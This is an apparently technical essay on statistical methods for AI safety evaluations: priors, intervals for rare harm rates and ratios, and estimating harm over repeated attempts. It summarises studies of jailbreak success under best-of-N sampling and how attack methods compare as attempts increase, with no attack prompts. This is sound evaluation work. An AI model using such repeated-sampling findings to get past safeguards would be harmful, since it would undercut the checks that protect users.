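With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer gives a likelihood ratio of 1.54 in favor of the higher rate, so it changes the odds more than a clean result would. If the higher rate is p and the lower is p/2, the log likelihood ratio over n prompts is about −np/2 for a clean result and ln 2 − np/2 for one harmful answer. These are equal in size when p is ln 2/n, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts and 0.17% for 400. A clean result is stronger evidence than one harmful answer only when p is above this value.

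Kaur finds that, when the elevated rate is 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. Both results are evidence for the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would be expected to give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts. With that many prompts, a single harm counts against the model only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27%.

All of this assumes independent trials drawn from the kind of prompts the evaluator cares about. Variations on one template tend to succeed or fail together, which makes a clean result more likely at any given harm rate and therefore less informative. Kaur counts a hundred prompts as one trial when an expert adapts each to the previous reply, but that trial can still be valuable. If the expert's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign divides the odds that the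 model is unsafe by nine. About 4,400 clean prompts would reduce the odds by the same factor if the harm rate were 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for acceptable ones. To estimate the 90%, the evaluator has to try the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous capability.

### Pooling and priors

Pooling adds information from other tests. Suppose the new model gives 0, 1 and 2 harmful answers in three tests of equal size, and the old one gives 4, 3 and 5. The Mantel–Haenszel method adds the counts before dividing, weighting them if the tests differ in size, and gives 3/12, or 0.25. According to the documentation for the statistical package metafor, this method needs no added constant unless one model's count is zero in every test. The pooled ratio describes the first test only if the true ratio is similar in all three. Active Site's hierarchical model makes a similar but weaker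 assumption.

Zeros also disrupt logistic regression, because the best-fitting coefficient is infinite when a condition has no harmful answers. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) reports that the ordinary fit was often unstable in simulations with 100 observations and an event rate of about 1%. An unstable fit is a sign of sparse data and does not show that the true rate is zero. *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) lists several remedies, including more data, exact methods and Firth's correction, which penalises extreme coefficients. In a simple comparison of two models, Firth's correction is equivalent to adding one half to each count, which makes the estimate finite but adds no evidence.

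An added constant can also be understood as a Bayesian prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believed about the harm rate before the test. With a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, the estimated rate after *x* harmful answers in *n* prompts is (*x* + *a*)/(*n* + *a* + *b*), as if the evaluator had already tested *a* + *b* prompts and *a* of them had produced harmful answers. Each prior in the table below can arguably be called neutral.

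| Prior | Estimate for 0 in 400 | 95% upper bound for 0 in 400 | Estimate for 12 in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.25% | 0.74% | 3.23% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.12% | 0.48% | 3.12% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.025% | 0.15% | 3.02% |

Dividing the new model's estimate by the old model's under each prior gives ratios of 0.077, 0.040 and 0.008, the same as adding 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Repeating an analysis with several priors shows how much the result depends on them. Here the choice of prior changes the new model's upper bound fivefold but the old model's estimate by only 7%. Cochrane warns in its training slides that supposedly non-informative priors may dominate a meta-analysis of rare events.

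Winkler and colleagues recommend an informative prior instead, because each of these three priors puts half its probability on rates above 50%. For the contrast agent, they assume that the average risk is 0.15%, which was the old agent's rate, and that there is a 95% chance the risk is below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits both assumptions. After 167 patients without a reaction, it gives an upper bound of 0.11% on the risk.

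It also helps to check what a prior implies before any data arrive. This prior gives about a two-thirds chance that the risk is below one in a million, which few doctors would assume about a new drug. A Beta(1, 666) prior has the same average but puts much less weight near zero, and its upper bound after the same 167 patients is 0.36%. Reporting the bounds from both priors beside the rule-of-three bound of 1.8% shows readers how much of the answer comes from the prior.

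## Which intervals hold up in small evaluations

If a metric depends on a single harm rate, an evaluator can convert a good interval for the rate into an equally good interval for the metric. Metrics that depend on two rates require different methods, and several popular methods give intervals that are far too narrow or too wide when counts are small. In the running example, the better methods give similar intervals for the risk ratio, from about 0.2 to 1.3.

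### Converting an interval for one rate

The Wilson interval for the old model's rate of harmful answers, 1.7% to 5.2%, converts to log-odds of −4.04 to −2.91, or to one harmful answer in every 19 to 58. The second conversion reverses the endpoints because a higher rate means fewer answers per harmful one.

Converting the two ends of an interval for p fails when the metric rises and then falls as p increases. For example, if each answer gets one of two labels and p is the chance of the first label, the chance that two independent answers get different labels is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p is 50%. If the interval for p runs from 40% to 60%, both ends convert to 48%, so the converted interval leaves out the peak.

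A converted interval is only as reliable as the original. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods by an interval score, which combines width with a penalty for missing the true value. For yes-or-no results, the Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior scored best on simulated data, and both had good coverage on real evaluations. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Wilson coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%. The lowest coverage was 89%, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%.

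### Combining intervals for two rates

Fay and Hunsberger (2017) observe that statisticians still have no consensus method for comparing two rates. Dividing the extremes of the two Wilson intervals gives a wider range than necessary, because it allows for both estimates being badly wrong at once, in opposite directions. Here the new model's lower limit divided by the old model's upper limit is 0.13, and the new model's upper limit divided by the old model's lower limit is 1.9. If the two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation, a 95% interval for their difference needs to be only 1.41 times as wide as each separate interval. Combining the extremes makes it twice as wide, which raises the coverage to about 99.4%.

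The method of variance estimates recovery (MOVER) combines the intervals properly. Suppose A and B are independent estimates with limits l and u. The interval for the difference between the true values runs from

A − B − √[ (A − l_A)² + (u_B − B)² ]

to

A − B + √[ (u_A − A)² + (B − l_B)² ].

The lower limit uses the bottom of A's interval and the top of B's, because the difference is smallest when A's true value is low and B's is high. Squaring the distances before adding them treats the errors as independent, just as adding variances does. The biostatistics text *Confidence intervals* notes that if the separate intervals come from the simple method, the formula gives the simple interval for a difference. It recommends using Wilson limits in the formula instead, which is known as Newcombe's method. *Interval Estimation for a Difference Between Intraclass Kappa Statistics* (Donner and Zou,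 2002) applies Newcombe's idea to kappa, a measure of agreement between raters.

In the running example, Newcombe's method gives an interval of −3.8 to +0.7 percentage points for the difference in harm rates. For the ratio, the evaluator takes the logarithms of the estimates and their Wilson limits. The distances from the estimates to the relevant limits are 0.78 and 0.54, which combine to 0.95, and the distances on the other side also combine to 0.95. The interval for the log ratio is therefore −1.64 to 0.25, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.19 to 1.29.

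Logarithms fail if a count is zero, but another version of MOVER works on the ratio directly. R Documentation's *MOVER-R method by Donner and Zhou (2012)* describes software that needs only the two estimates and their limits. The upper limit is the value of θ, above the estimated ratio, that solves

(p̂₁ − θp̂₀)² = (u₁ − p̂₁)² + θ²(p̂₀ − l₀)².

This interval uses Fieller's equation with the distances to the Wilson limits in place of 1.96 standard errors. If the new model gives no harmful answers and the old one gives 12, the upper limit for the ratio of the new rate to the old is 0.35, close to the 0.36 from the conditional binomial method.

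Converting an interval for the difference between two rates into one for the number needed to treat, the reciprocal of that difference, needs care. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011) discuss this measure in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*. In the running example, the new model avoids one harmful answer in every 67 prompts. The interval for the difference includes zero, where the reciprocal jumps from plus to minus infinity, so the converted interval has two pieces. The data are compatible with one harmful answer avoided per 26 or more prompts, or one added per 153 or more.

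### The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues

Bowyer and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of interval methods for language-model evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates at random from 0 to 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in all. They computed intervals at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often each method's intervals contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment five times.

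Every experiment included a simple interval based on the central limit theorem, a bootstrap interval, and a Bayesian credible interval with a uniform prior on each success rate. For the bootstrap, the team drew 10,000 new datasets from the observed results, with replacement, each the same size as the original, and recomputed the metric for each one. The middle 95% of the recomputed values formed the interval.

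For a single rate, the simple and bootstrap intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the intended coverage at every sample size, and the Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. The simple and bootstrap intervals have zero width when a model gets every question right or every question wrong.

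When two models were tested on separate questions, the simple interval for the difference between them again had far too low coverage in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues say Newcombe's method is better but harder to implement and missing from standard libraries. However, Fagerland and colleagues list it as available in R, SAS, Stata and one other package as of 2011.

Odds ratio intervals derived from Fisher's exact test guarantee at least the stated coverage, but they were much too wide when tested. With 10 questions per model, 17% of them had infinite width, and with 100 questions 1.9% still did. They are so wide because Fisher's test, as a 1969 result showed, is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis whose prior assumes perfect performance from one model and complete failure from the other. Some bootstrap intervals were also practically infinite, while the Bayesian intervals had close to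 the intended coverage.

Two experiments dropped the assumption of independent results. In the first, questions came in clusters, such as several questions about one passage, and a model's success rate varied between clusters. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at all sample sizes. Adjusting the standard errors for clustering did not fix the simple interval's coverage. In the second, two models answered the same questions, and their results were usually positively correlated. All the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference between the models had poor coverage in small samples. The team recommends a Bayesian model of the pairing, or the unpaired Bayesian interval as an easier alternative.

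The last experiment concerned the F1 score, which summarises how well a classifier, such as a detector of harmful outputs, finds its targets. It combines precision, the share of flagged items that are true targets, and recall, the share of targets that the classifier flags. From the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), the score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

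Bowyer and colleagues derive its delta-method standard error:

√[ F1(1 − F1)(2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN) ].

A detector with 30 true positives, 10 false positives and 20 false negatives has an F1 of 0.67 and a standard error of 0.057, however many harmless outputs it correctly leaves unflagged. The bootstrap intervals were again too narrow in this experiment, and the Bayesian intervals had close to the intended coverage.

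### Does the central limit theorem apply to ratios?

The log odds ratio and log risk ratio are approximately normal in large samples, provided both true rates lie strictly between 0 and 1. This follows from the central limit theorem and the delta method together. Bowyer and colleagues state that the theorem does not extend to the ratio of two rates or to their odds ratio, which is true of the theorem alone because neither metric is an average of independent results. However, their paper's appendix gives the combined result for any differentiable function. Normal-based intervals for these metrics can therefore be used in principle, although they can fail in small samples.

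The experiments also did not include the Woolf interval, the usual normal-based interval for an odds ratio. They therefore do not show how well it performs, and the excessive width of Fisher-based intervals is not evidence against it.

### Rare harms and the choice of prior

The Bayesian intervals had a built-in advantage in the main experiments because the true values came from the same prior that the analysis assumed. Under that condition, 95% credible intervals contain the true value exactly 95% of the time on average, whatever the sample size. The Bayesian results there therefore mostly confirm that the calculations were correct.

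Bowyer and colleagues report a more informative test in the appendix. They kept the uniform prior but generated data from other distributions, one centred on a success rate of 17% and another on 83%, and from fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. With little data, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but their coverage generally did not fall below that of the simple method, and the excess width shrank fairly quickly as the samples grew. The clustered Bayesian model also stayed close to the intended coverage, although these tests did not change the assumed distribution of differences between clusters.

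None of these tests used harm rates of 1% to 3%. The closest was a success rate of 95%, which is equivalent to a failure rate of 5%. Only 3% of uniformly drawn rates are below 3%, so we can learn little about rare harms from averages over them. But for a single true rate, we can calculate coverage exactly by adding up the probabilities of all the counts whose intervals contain that rate.

| True harm rate | Prompts | Simple interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval, uniform prior |
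|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100 | 80.2% | 96.9% | 96.9% |
| 1.5% | 100 | 77.9% | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| 3% | 400 | 94.6% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| 1.5% | 400 | 93.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% |

Avoiding the simple method in small samples therefore matters even more for rare harms than one would expect from the published average of 92.5%. With 400 prompts, the simple method does almost as well as the others at these rates. The Wilson and Bayesian columns are identical because, in these four cases, both methods' intervals contain the true rate for the same counts.

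Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior fail when harms are extremely rare. If the new model's true rate of harmful answers were 0.001%, nearly every evaluation of 400 prompts would produce none. The interval would then start at 0.006%, above the true rate. An evaluator who counts zero harmful answers should therefore report only an upper limit.

### Risk ratios and odds ratios with few events

Fagerland and colleagues calculated exact coverage for many pairs of rates and sample sizes. For the risk ratio, the Koopman interval was almost always the best of the approximate methods, even with ten observations per group. It can be too narrow when the rates are low and the groups differ in size, as they might if an evaluator gives a new model far fewer prompts than the old one. Fagerland and colleagues do not recommend the log method with fewer than 75 observations per group, because its intervals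 are usually too wide.

*Confidence Intervals for a Ratio of Two Independent Binomial Proportions* (Price and Bonett, 2008) seemed to contradict this. According to Fagerland and colleagues, it found the log method's coverage far too low, and the likely cause of the disagreement is the treatment of zero counts. When a zero makes the interval impossible to compute, Fagerland and colleagues count it as running from zero to infinity, which always contains the true ratio. Leaving these cases out gives results like Price and Bonett's. Price and Bonett also propose an approximate Bayesian interval that is easy to compute and performs much like the Koopman interval.

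The same convention explains why the Woolf interval has high coverage when events are rare. With ten observations per group and true rates of 10% and 5%, Agresti found coverage of 99.96%. But at least one group has no events in about 74% of such samples, and Agresti then counts the interval as containing every possible odds ratio, so it always covers the true value. In evaluations like the running example, zero counts are too rare to have this effect.

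The Gart interval, which adds one half to every count, always gives finite limits. In Agresti's calculations, its coverage was good for moderate odds ratios, but with ten observations per group it began to deteriorate at odds ratios above about 11 and became very poor in some cases above 55. The Gart interval also tends to miss the true odds ratio by lying too close to 1. For random sample sizes between 5 and 50, this error occurred 3.9% of the time and the opposite error 0.7%. A safety comparison that uses this interval is therefore more likely to understate a large change than to exaggerate it.

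A medical trial discussed by Fagerland and colleagues shows how much the choice of method can matter. Seven of the 34 children in cardiac arrest who received a standard dose of epinephrine survived for 24 hours, compared with 1 of the 34 who received a high dose.

| Metric | Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio for survival, 7.0 | Log method | 0.91 to 54 |
| | Koopman | 1.21 to 43 |
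| Odds ratio, 8.6 | Woolf | 0.99 to 74 |
| | Gart | 0.98 to 38 |
| | Cornfield exact (Fisher-based) | 0.97 to 397 |
| | Baptista–Pike mid-p | 1.33 to 99 |

The mid-p method works like an exact test but counts only half the probability of the observed result when computing the p-value. This removes much of the exact interval's excess width, but 95% coverage is no longer guaranteed. For odds ratios, Fagerland and colleagues recommend the Baptista–Pike mid-p interval, or the Gart interval if software for the first is unavailable and the odds ratio is not extreme. Martín Andrés, Herranz Tejedor and Álvarez Hernández (2019) compared 22 methods for the odds ratio and preferred those based on the likelihood-ratio test. They found one of the logit intervals acceptable in moderate cases but very wide.

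### Corrections for bias and skewness

In *Re-Examining Confidence Intervals for Ratios of Parameters*, Ratsimalahelo (2025) used simulations to compare intervals for ratios of averages. The methods were Fieller's method, the delta method applied directly to the ratio, and more elaborate versions that correct for bias, skewness or both. The skewness correction uses an Edgeworth expansion, which adjusts the normal distribution's cut-off points to allow for a lopsided distribution.

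With normally distributed data, every method had coverage close to 95%. With 25 pairs of skewed, weakly correlated observations, coverage was 90% for Fieller's method and the bias-corrected delta method, and 85% for the delta method. The two Edgeworth versions were also close to 90% and did better than the others when the correlation was strongly positive.

These figures need caution. Intervals for a ratio of averages should become about six times narrower as the sample grows from 25 to 1,000, but the published widths shrink by no more than a third for these skewed data and hardly at all for the normally distributed data. The simulations also used continuous data, so they do not directly test ratios of rare events.

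In the running example, applying the delta method directly to the ratio gives 0.5 plus or minus 0.485, or 0.01 to 0.99. This interval excludes 1 and would suggest a statistically significant reduction. If the evaluator instead divides the old rate by the new one, the same method gives 0.06 to 3.94, which includes 1. The log method avoids this contradiction because inverting a ratio only changes the sign of its logarithm. Ratsimalahelo's bias correction makes the delta interval worse. The corrected interval runs from −0.05 to 0.97, although a ratio of harm rates cannot be negative.

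### Sampling from the posterior

The Bayesian recipe in Bowyer and colleagues' paper works for almost any derived metric. With a uniform prior, the posterior distribution of a harm rate after x harmful answers in n prompts is Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x). To get an interval for a metric, the evaluator:

1. draws a harm rate for the new model from Beta(7, 395) and one for the old model from Beta(13, 389);
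2. computes the metric from the two draws;
3. repeats this many times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

In the running example, this gives intervals of about 0.20 to 1.29 for the risk ratio, 0.19 to 1.29 for the odds ratio and −3.7 to +0.6 percentage points for the difference. The new model has the lower rate in about 92% of draws, which is the posterior probability that it is less harmful. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the interval for the risk ratio is 0.18 to 1.27, so the choice between these two priors matters little here.

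The paper's example code uses 2,000 draws, which leaves random errors of around 3% in the limits of the risk ratio. Using 100,000 draws cuts them to about 0.4% and adds almost no computing time. Percentile intervals also convert exactly between scales, so taking the logarithm of the limits for the odds ratio gives the limits for the log odds ratio. Highest-density intervals, which contain the most probable values, do not convert this way.

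The methods give the following intervals for the risk ratio in the running example:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Extremes of the two Wilson intervals | 0.13 to 1.9 |
| Delta method on the ratio itself | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| Fieller | 0.10 to 1.35 |
| Log method | 0.19 to 1.32 |
| MOVER with Wilson limits | 0.19 to 1.29 |
| Koopman | 0.20 to 1.27 |
| Posterior sampling, uniform prior | 0.20 to 1.29 |

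### Choosing a method

With 6 and 12 harmful answers, the last four methods in the table are practically interchangeable. The choice of method matters more when a model gives only one or two harmful answers, and most when it gives none.

These methods need an adjustment for pairing when both models answer the same prompts. *Confidence Intervals for a Ratio of Binomial Proportions Based on Paired Data* (Bonett and Price, 2006) gives two easy-to-compute intervals for a paired risk ratio, both of which combine Wilson intervals. The R package ratesci, on CRAN, provides MOVER intervals and score intervals similar to Koopman's for differences, risk ratios and odds ratios, including paired versions.

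| Metric | Harmful answers | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| One rate, or a metric that only rises or only falls with it | Any number | Wilson limits, converted at each end |
| Difference between two rates | Any number | Newcombe |
| Risk ratio | Six or more from each model | Koopman, MOVER, posterior sampling or the log method |
| Risk ratio | One to five from either model, none at zero | Koopman or posterior sampling |
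| Risk ratio | None from the new model | Upper limit only, from the conditional binomial method or MOVER |
| Risk ratio | None from the old model | Lower limit only, from the conditional binomial method |
| Risk ratio | None from either model | No useful interval; report the difference |
| Odds ratio | At least one from each model | Baptista–Pike mid-p, or Gart if the ratio is between about 0.1 and 10 |
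| Risk ratio on shared prompts | At least one from each model | Bonett and Price's paired intervals |
| F1 score | Any number | Posterior sampling |

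## The chance of harm over repeated attempts

A user who gets a refusal can try again, so safety reports often give the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In the running example, this chance for ten attempts is 26.3% for the old model and 14.0% for the new one, but these figures hold only if every prompt has the same chance of getting a harmful answer. If prompts differ, the true figures for someone who repeats one prompt could be as low as 3% and 1.5%. An evaluator has to collect several answers to each prompt to narrow that range. Predictions for more attempts than the evaluator made depend on assumptions about prompts that almost never get a harmful answer.

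### Two formulas and their biases

The counterpart of this metric is pᵏ, the chance that all k attempts succeed. It is useful when p is the chance of a good outcome, such as a refusal. GPT-6 Astra had a refusal rate of 91.5% in OpenAI's hacking tests. If that rate applied to every attempt and the attempts were independent, the model would refuse ten in a row only 41% of the time. In capability benchmarks, the two metrics are called pass@k (at least one success) and pass^k (all successes).

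The plug-in estimate of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is too low on average because the function's second derivative, −k(k − 1)(1 − p)ᵏ⁻², is negative. The plug-in estimate of pᵏ is too high on average because its second derivative, k(k − 1)pᵏ⁻², is positive. In safety work, both errors tend to make a model look better, because they understate the chance of a harmful answer and overstate the chance that refusals hold.

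The bias is small for a rate based on 400 answers but can be large for a single prompt. Suppose a prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time and the evaluator samples 20 answers. The true chance of at least one harmful answer in ten attempts is 40%, but the plug-in estimate averages 34%.

### An unbiased estimate

Suppose an evaluator samples n answers to one prompt and c of them are harmful. There are C(n, k) ways to choose a batch of k different answers from the n, and C(n − c, k) of those batches contain no harmful answer. The share of batches with at least one harmful answer is therefore

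1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

This estimate is unbiased. Any batch chosen without looking at the labels consists of k independent attempts, so it contains no harmful answers with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The expected fraction of batches with no harmful answers is therefore also (1 − p)ᵏ, even though the batches overlap.

If 1 of 20 sampled answers is harmful and k = 10, half of all possible batches of 10 include the harmful answer, so the estimate is 0.50. The plug-in estimate is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) attribute the corresponding gap for pᵏ to the difference between drawing with and without replacement. The plug-in formula in effect puts each answer back before the next draw, so harmless answers can repeat and the batch is more likely to miss the harmful one.

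The estimator requires k to be at most n, because a batch of 21 different answers can't be drawn from 20. Every unbiased estimator has the same limit, because the metric is a polynomial of degree k.

Milletarì and Kundu also give the estimator's exact variance. If q = 1 − p and wᵣ is the probability that two randomly chosen batches share exactly r answers, the variance is

w₁(q²ᵏ⁻¹ − q²ᵏ) + w₂(q²ᵏ⁻² − q²ᵏ) + … + wₖ(qᵏ − q²ᵏ).

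Two batches that share r answers contain 2k − r different answers, so both are harmless with probability q²ᵏ⁻ʳ. The standard error for the 5% prompt is 33 percentage points with 20 samples and 49 with a single batch of ten.

For this prompt, the plug-in estimate has a smaller standard error (28 points) and a slightly smaller total error. The unbiased estimator is more accurate when the evaluator averages over many prompts. With 100 such prompts, its standard error falls to about 3 points, while the plug-in estimate still has a bias of 6.5 points.

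When a prompt has produced no harmful answers, both methods estimate a zero chance of harm for every k, and putting the observed rate of zero into the variance formula gives a standard error of zero. But the rule of three still applies, so after 20 harmless answers the prompt's true rate could be as high as 14%.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) extend the estimator to graded scores. They study unlearning, which means training a model to forget specific material, and measure the expected score of the most revealing of k answers. Their estimator takes the highest score in each possible set of k answers and averages these maximums. With four answers scored 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the six possible pairs have an average maximum of 0.7. Models that seemed to have forgotten the material when they always chose the most likely next word often revealed it under random sampling. Leakage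 rose sharply with k for almost all the unlearning methods tested.

### Why the average rate is not enough

If every prompt has a 1% harm rate, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts at the same prompt is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If one prompt in 100 always draws a harmful answer and the rest never do, the average rate is also 1%, but the chance of harm over 100 attempts at a randomly chosen prompt stays at 1%, because repeating a prompt never changes the result.

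These two cases are the extremes. Because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is concave in p, Jensen's inequality implies that, for a given average rate, the chance of harm over k attempts is highest when every prompt has the same rate and lowest when each prompt's rate is either 0 or 1. If the observed rates in the running example are exact, the chance of harm over ten attempts is between 3% and 26.3% for the old model and between 1.5% and 14.0% for the new one. The ratio of the new model's chance to the old model's could then be anything from 0.06 to 4.7, so one answer per prompt is not enough to tell which model is safer against a persistent user.

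The average rate is enough to calculate the chance of harm over ten attempts if each attempt uses a different prompt drawn at random from the same population. The chance of harm on each attempt is then the average rate, however much the rate varies between prompts. A report should therefore state whether the k attempts repeat one request or use unrelated ones.

The ranking of attack methods can reverse in practice as the number of attempts grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attack methods on 159 harmful requests. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the paper's fitted models imply single-attempt success rates of about 27% for one method and 15% for another. The second method overtook the first by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts the first method's rate was 75% and the second's was 93%.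 The ratio of the first method's rate to the second's fell from 1.8 to 0.81.

An improvement on single attempts can also disappear when a model gets many attempts. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen-3.8-27b before and after further training on business tasks. The trained version's average success rate was 4 to 15 percentage points higher in each of five scenarios, but the share of tasks solved at least once in 5 or 20 attempts did not clearly differ between the two versions. The training seems mostly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

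In an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the average success rate on a single attempt stayed near 20% under most sampling settings, but the share of goals reached at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings became more random. Some prompts became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small chance that adds up over 49 attempts.

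### One attempt against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues examined attack success rates of 0.89 with 392 attempts per goal and 0.31 with one. The ratio of these rates is 2.9. If every attempt by the first method had the same chance of success, a chance of 0.56% would be enough to reach 0.89 in 392 attempts, and the ratio of the methods' single-attempt rates would be 0.02. If the first method instead always worked on 89% of goals and never on the rest, that ratio would be 2.9. A confidence interval around 2.9 would not reflect this uncertainty, because it describes only the sampling error in the two reported rates.

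The number of attempts can account for most of a jailbreak method's apparent advantage over unmodified prompts. One study gave 17 jailbreak methods about 50 attempts per goal but tried the unmodified prompts only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the unmodified prompts 50 times on Llama 2 7B Chat, they succeeded on 83% of the goals, compared with 88% for the earlier study's best method. The two studies used different judges, so the 5-point gap is imprecise, but most of the other methods scored below 60%.

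### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Evaluators often can't afford as many attempts as a determined attacker could make. Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, predicts the result by assuming that the chance of success varies between requests according to a Beta(α, β) distribution. Here the distribution describes real differences between requests, not an evaluator's beliefs. Averaged over requests, the chance that all k attempts fail is

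[β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)].

For large k, this is approximately proportional to k^(−α). A small α means that many requests have success rates close to zero, so the share of requests that have never succeeded falls slowly. If the new model's harm rates followed a Beta(0.1, 6.57) distribution, with an average of 1.5%, the chance of harm would be 9% in ten attempts and 25% in 100. If every request had the same 1.5% rate, it would be 14% in ten attempts and 78% in 100.

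SABER finds the α and β that make the observed success counts most likely. Its main version then starts from Sₙ, the share of requests that succeeded at least once in n attempts, and predicts the share for a larger number N as

1 − (1 − Sₙ) × (n/N)^α.

If the number of attempts increased tenfold, 69% of the requests not yet broken would stay unbroken with α = 0.16, but only 15% would with α = 0.81.

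Feng and colleagues tested this on 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges, with 10,000 real attempts per request to establish the true rates. Predicting the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100, SABER had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 published errors average 1.66.)

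The baseline is easy to beat because it puts each request's observed rate into the plug-in formula, so it predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. Still, SABER's predictions are accurate enough to be useful for these systems. They were too low in nine of the 12 cases, by as much as 6 points, and underestimating risk is the more dangerous error in a safety estimate. Attacks also succeeded often on the models tested, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, with success rates of 72% or more after 1,000 attempts. The results are therefore little evidence of how accurate SABER would be for a model that gives harmful answers to one request in a thousand.

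SABER's simplest confidence interval allows for error in α but treats Sₙ as exact. Sₙ is measured on only 159 requests, so it has a standard error of up to 4 percentage points when used as an estimate for similar requests in general. The interval is too narrow for that use.

### Beta mixtures

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, which can represent separate groups of easy and hard tasks. They choose the number of distributions using a criterion that penalises extra parameters, and 95% of the fits used only one.

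They tested it on reasoning questions, where success means a correct answer, using 104 model-benchmark pairs with 80 recorded attempts per question. They gave each method between 5 and 80 of those attempts. The table shows each method's average error, in percentage points, in estimating the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The reference value is the unbiased estimate from all 80 attempts.

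| Questions | k compared with attempts seen | Plug-in | Unbiased | Beta mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths contests, first collection | No larger | 1.19 | 0.88 | 1.72 |
| | Larger | 4.89 | Not available | 2.91 |
| Maths contests, second collection | No larger | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| | Larger | 3.70 | Not available | 2.79 |
| Graduate-level questions | No larger | 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| | Larger | 7.18 | Not available | 0.70 |

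The unbiased estimator was the most accurate wherever it could be used, and the mixture was the most accurate where it could not. The comparison slightly favours the unbiased estimator, because with all 80 attempts it equals the reference and so has no error. The mixture did best on the graduate-level questions, probably because each fit used 3,600 of them, compared with only 30 to 53 questions for each maths contest.

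The same pattern holds for the chance that all k attempts succeed. When k was larger than the number of attempts observed, the mixture's average errors were 0.8 to 5.0 points, compared with 6.0 to 9.5 points for the plug-in estimate.

Tironi and colleagues also derive delta-method intervals from the fitted parameters. They computed these intervals for three metrics on each of 20 models, using a 30-question contest with five attempts per question and k = 60. All 60 intervals contained the reference value. However, the intervals allow for a different draw of questions while the reference uses the same 30, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears. The intervals were also wide, averaging 25 to 30 points. They assume that the mixture is the right kind of model, the questions are independent draws, and the number of components is correct.

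### The tail near zero

A prompt with a harm rate of 0.1% has about a 90% chance of giving no harmful answers in 100 attempts, but about a 63% chance of giving at least one in 1,000 attempts. After 100 harmless answers, an evaluator can hardly tell it from a prompt that never gives a harmful one. Predictions for 1,000 attempts depend on how many prompts rarely fail and how many never do, and a Beta model derives those numbers from the shape of its curve.

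A single Beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds if it is repeated enough, because it gives no weight to a per-attempt success rate of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which some requests never succeed, so the overall success rate levels off below 100%, but their main results do not use it. In their checks of the Beta assumption, nine of the 12 combinations passed. They attribute the three failures partly to too many requests with rates near 0 or 1.

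Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that testing more prompts cannot make up for having too few attempts per prompt. Let p be a prompt's chance of producing harm in one attempt. With n attempts per prompt, the counts of harmful responses can be used to estimate the averages of p, p², up to pⁿ across prompts. When k is larger than n, the chance of harm in k attempts also depends on higher powers of p. Two populations of prompts can therefore produce the same distribution of counts but have different chances of harm over k attempts. Except in special cases, the data are consistent with a range of answers even with an unlimited number of prompts.

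The range can be very wide. Singh and Singh used public data with 10,000 attempts per problem to calculate what an evaluation with unlimited problems, but only 16 attempts at each, could establish. For Llama-3-70B on a set of maths problems, the share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts could be from 0.003% to 7.6%. The estimate from the full data was 3.1%. With 64 attempts per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.08% and 3.19%. On a set of programming problems, 16 attempts gave a range of 50% to 78%, which is much narrower in relative terms.

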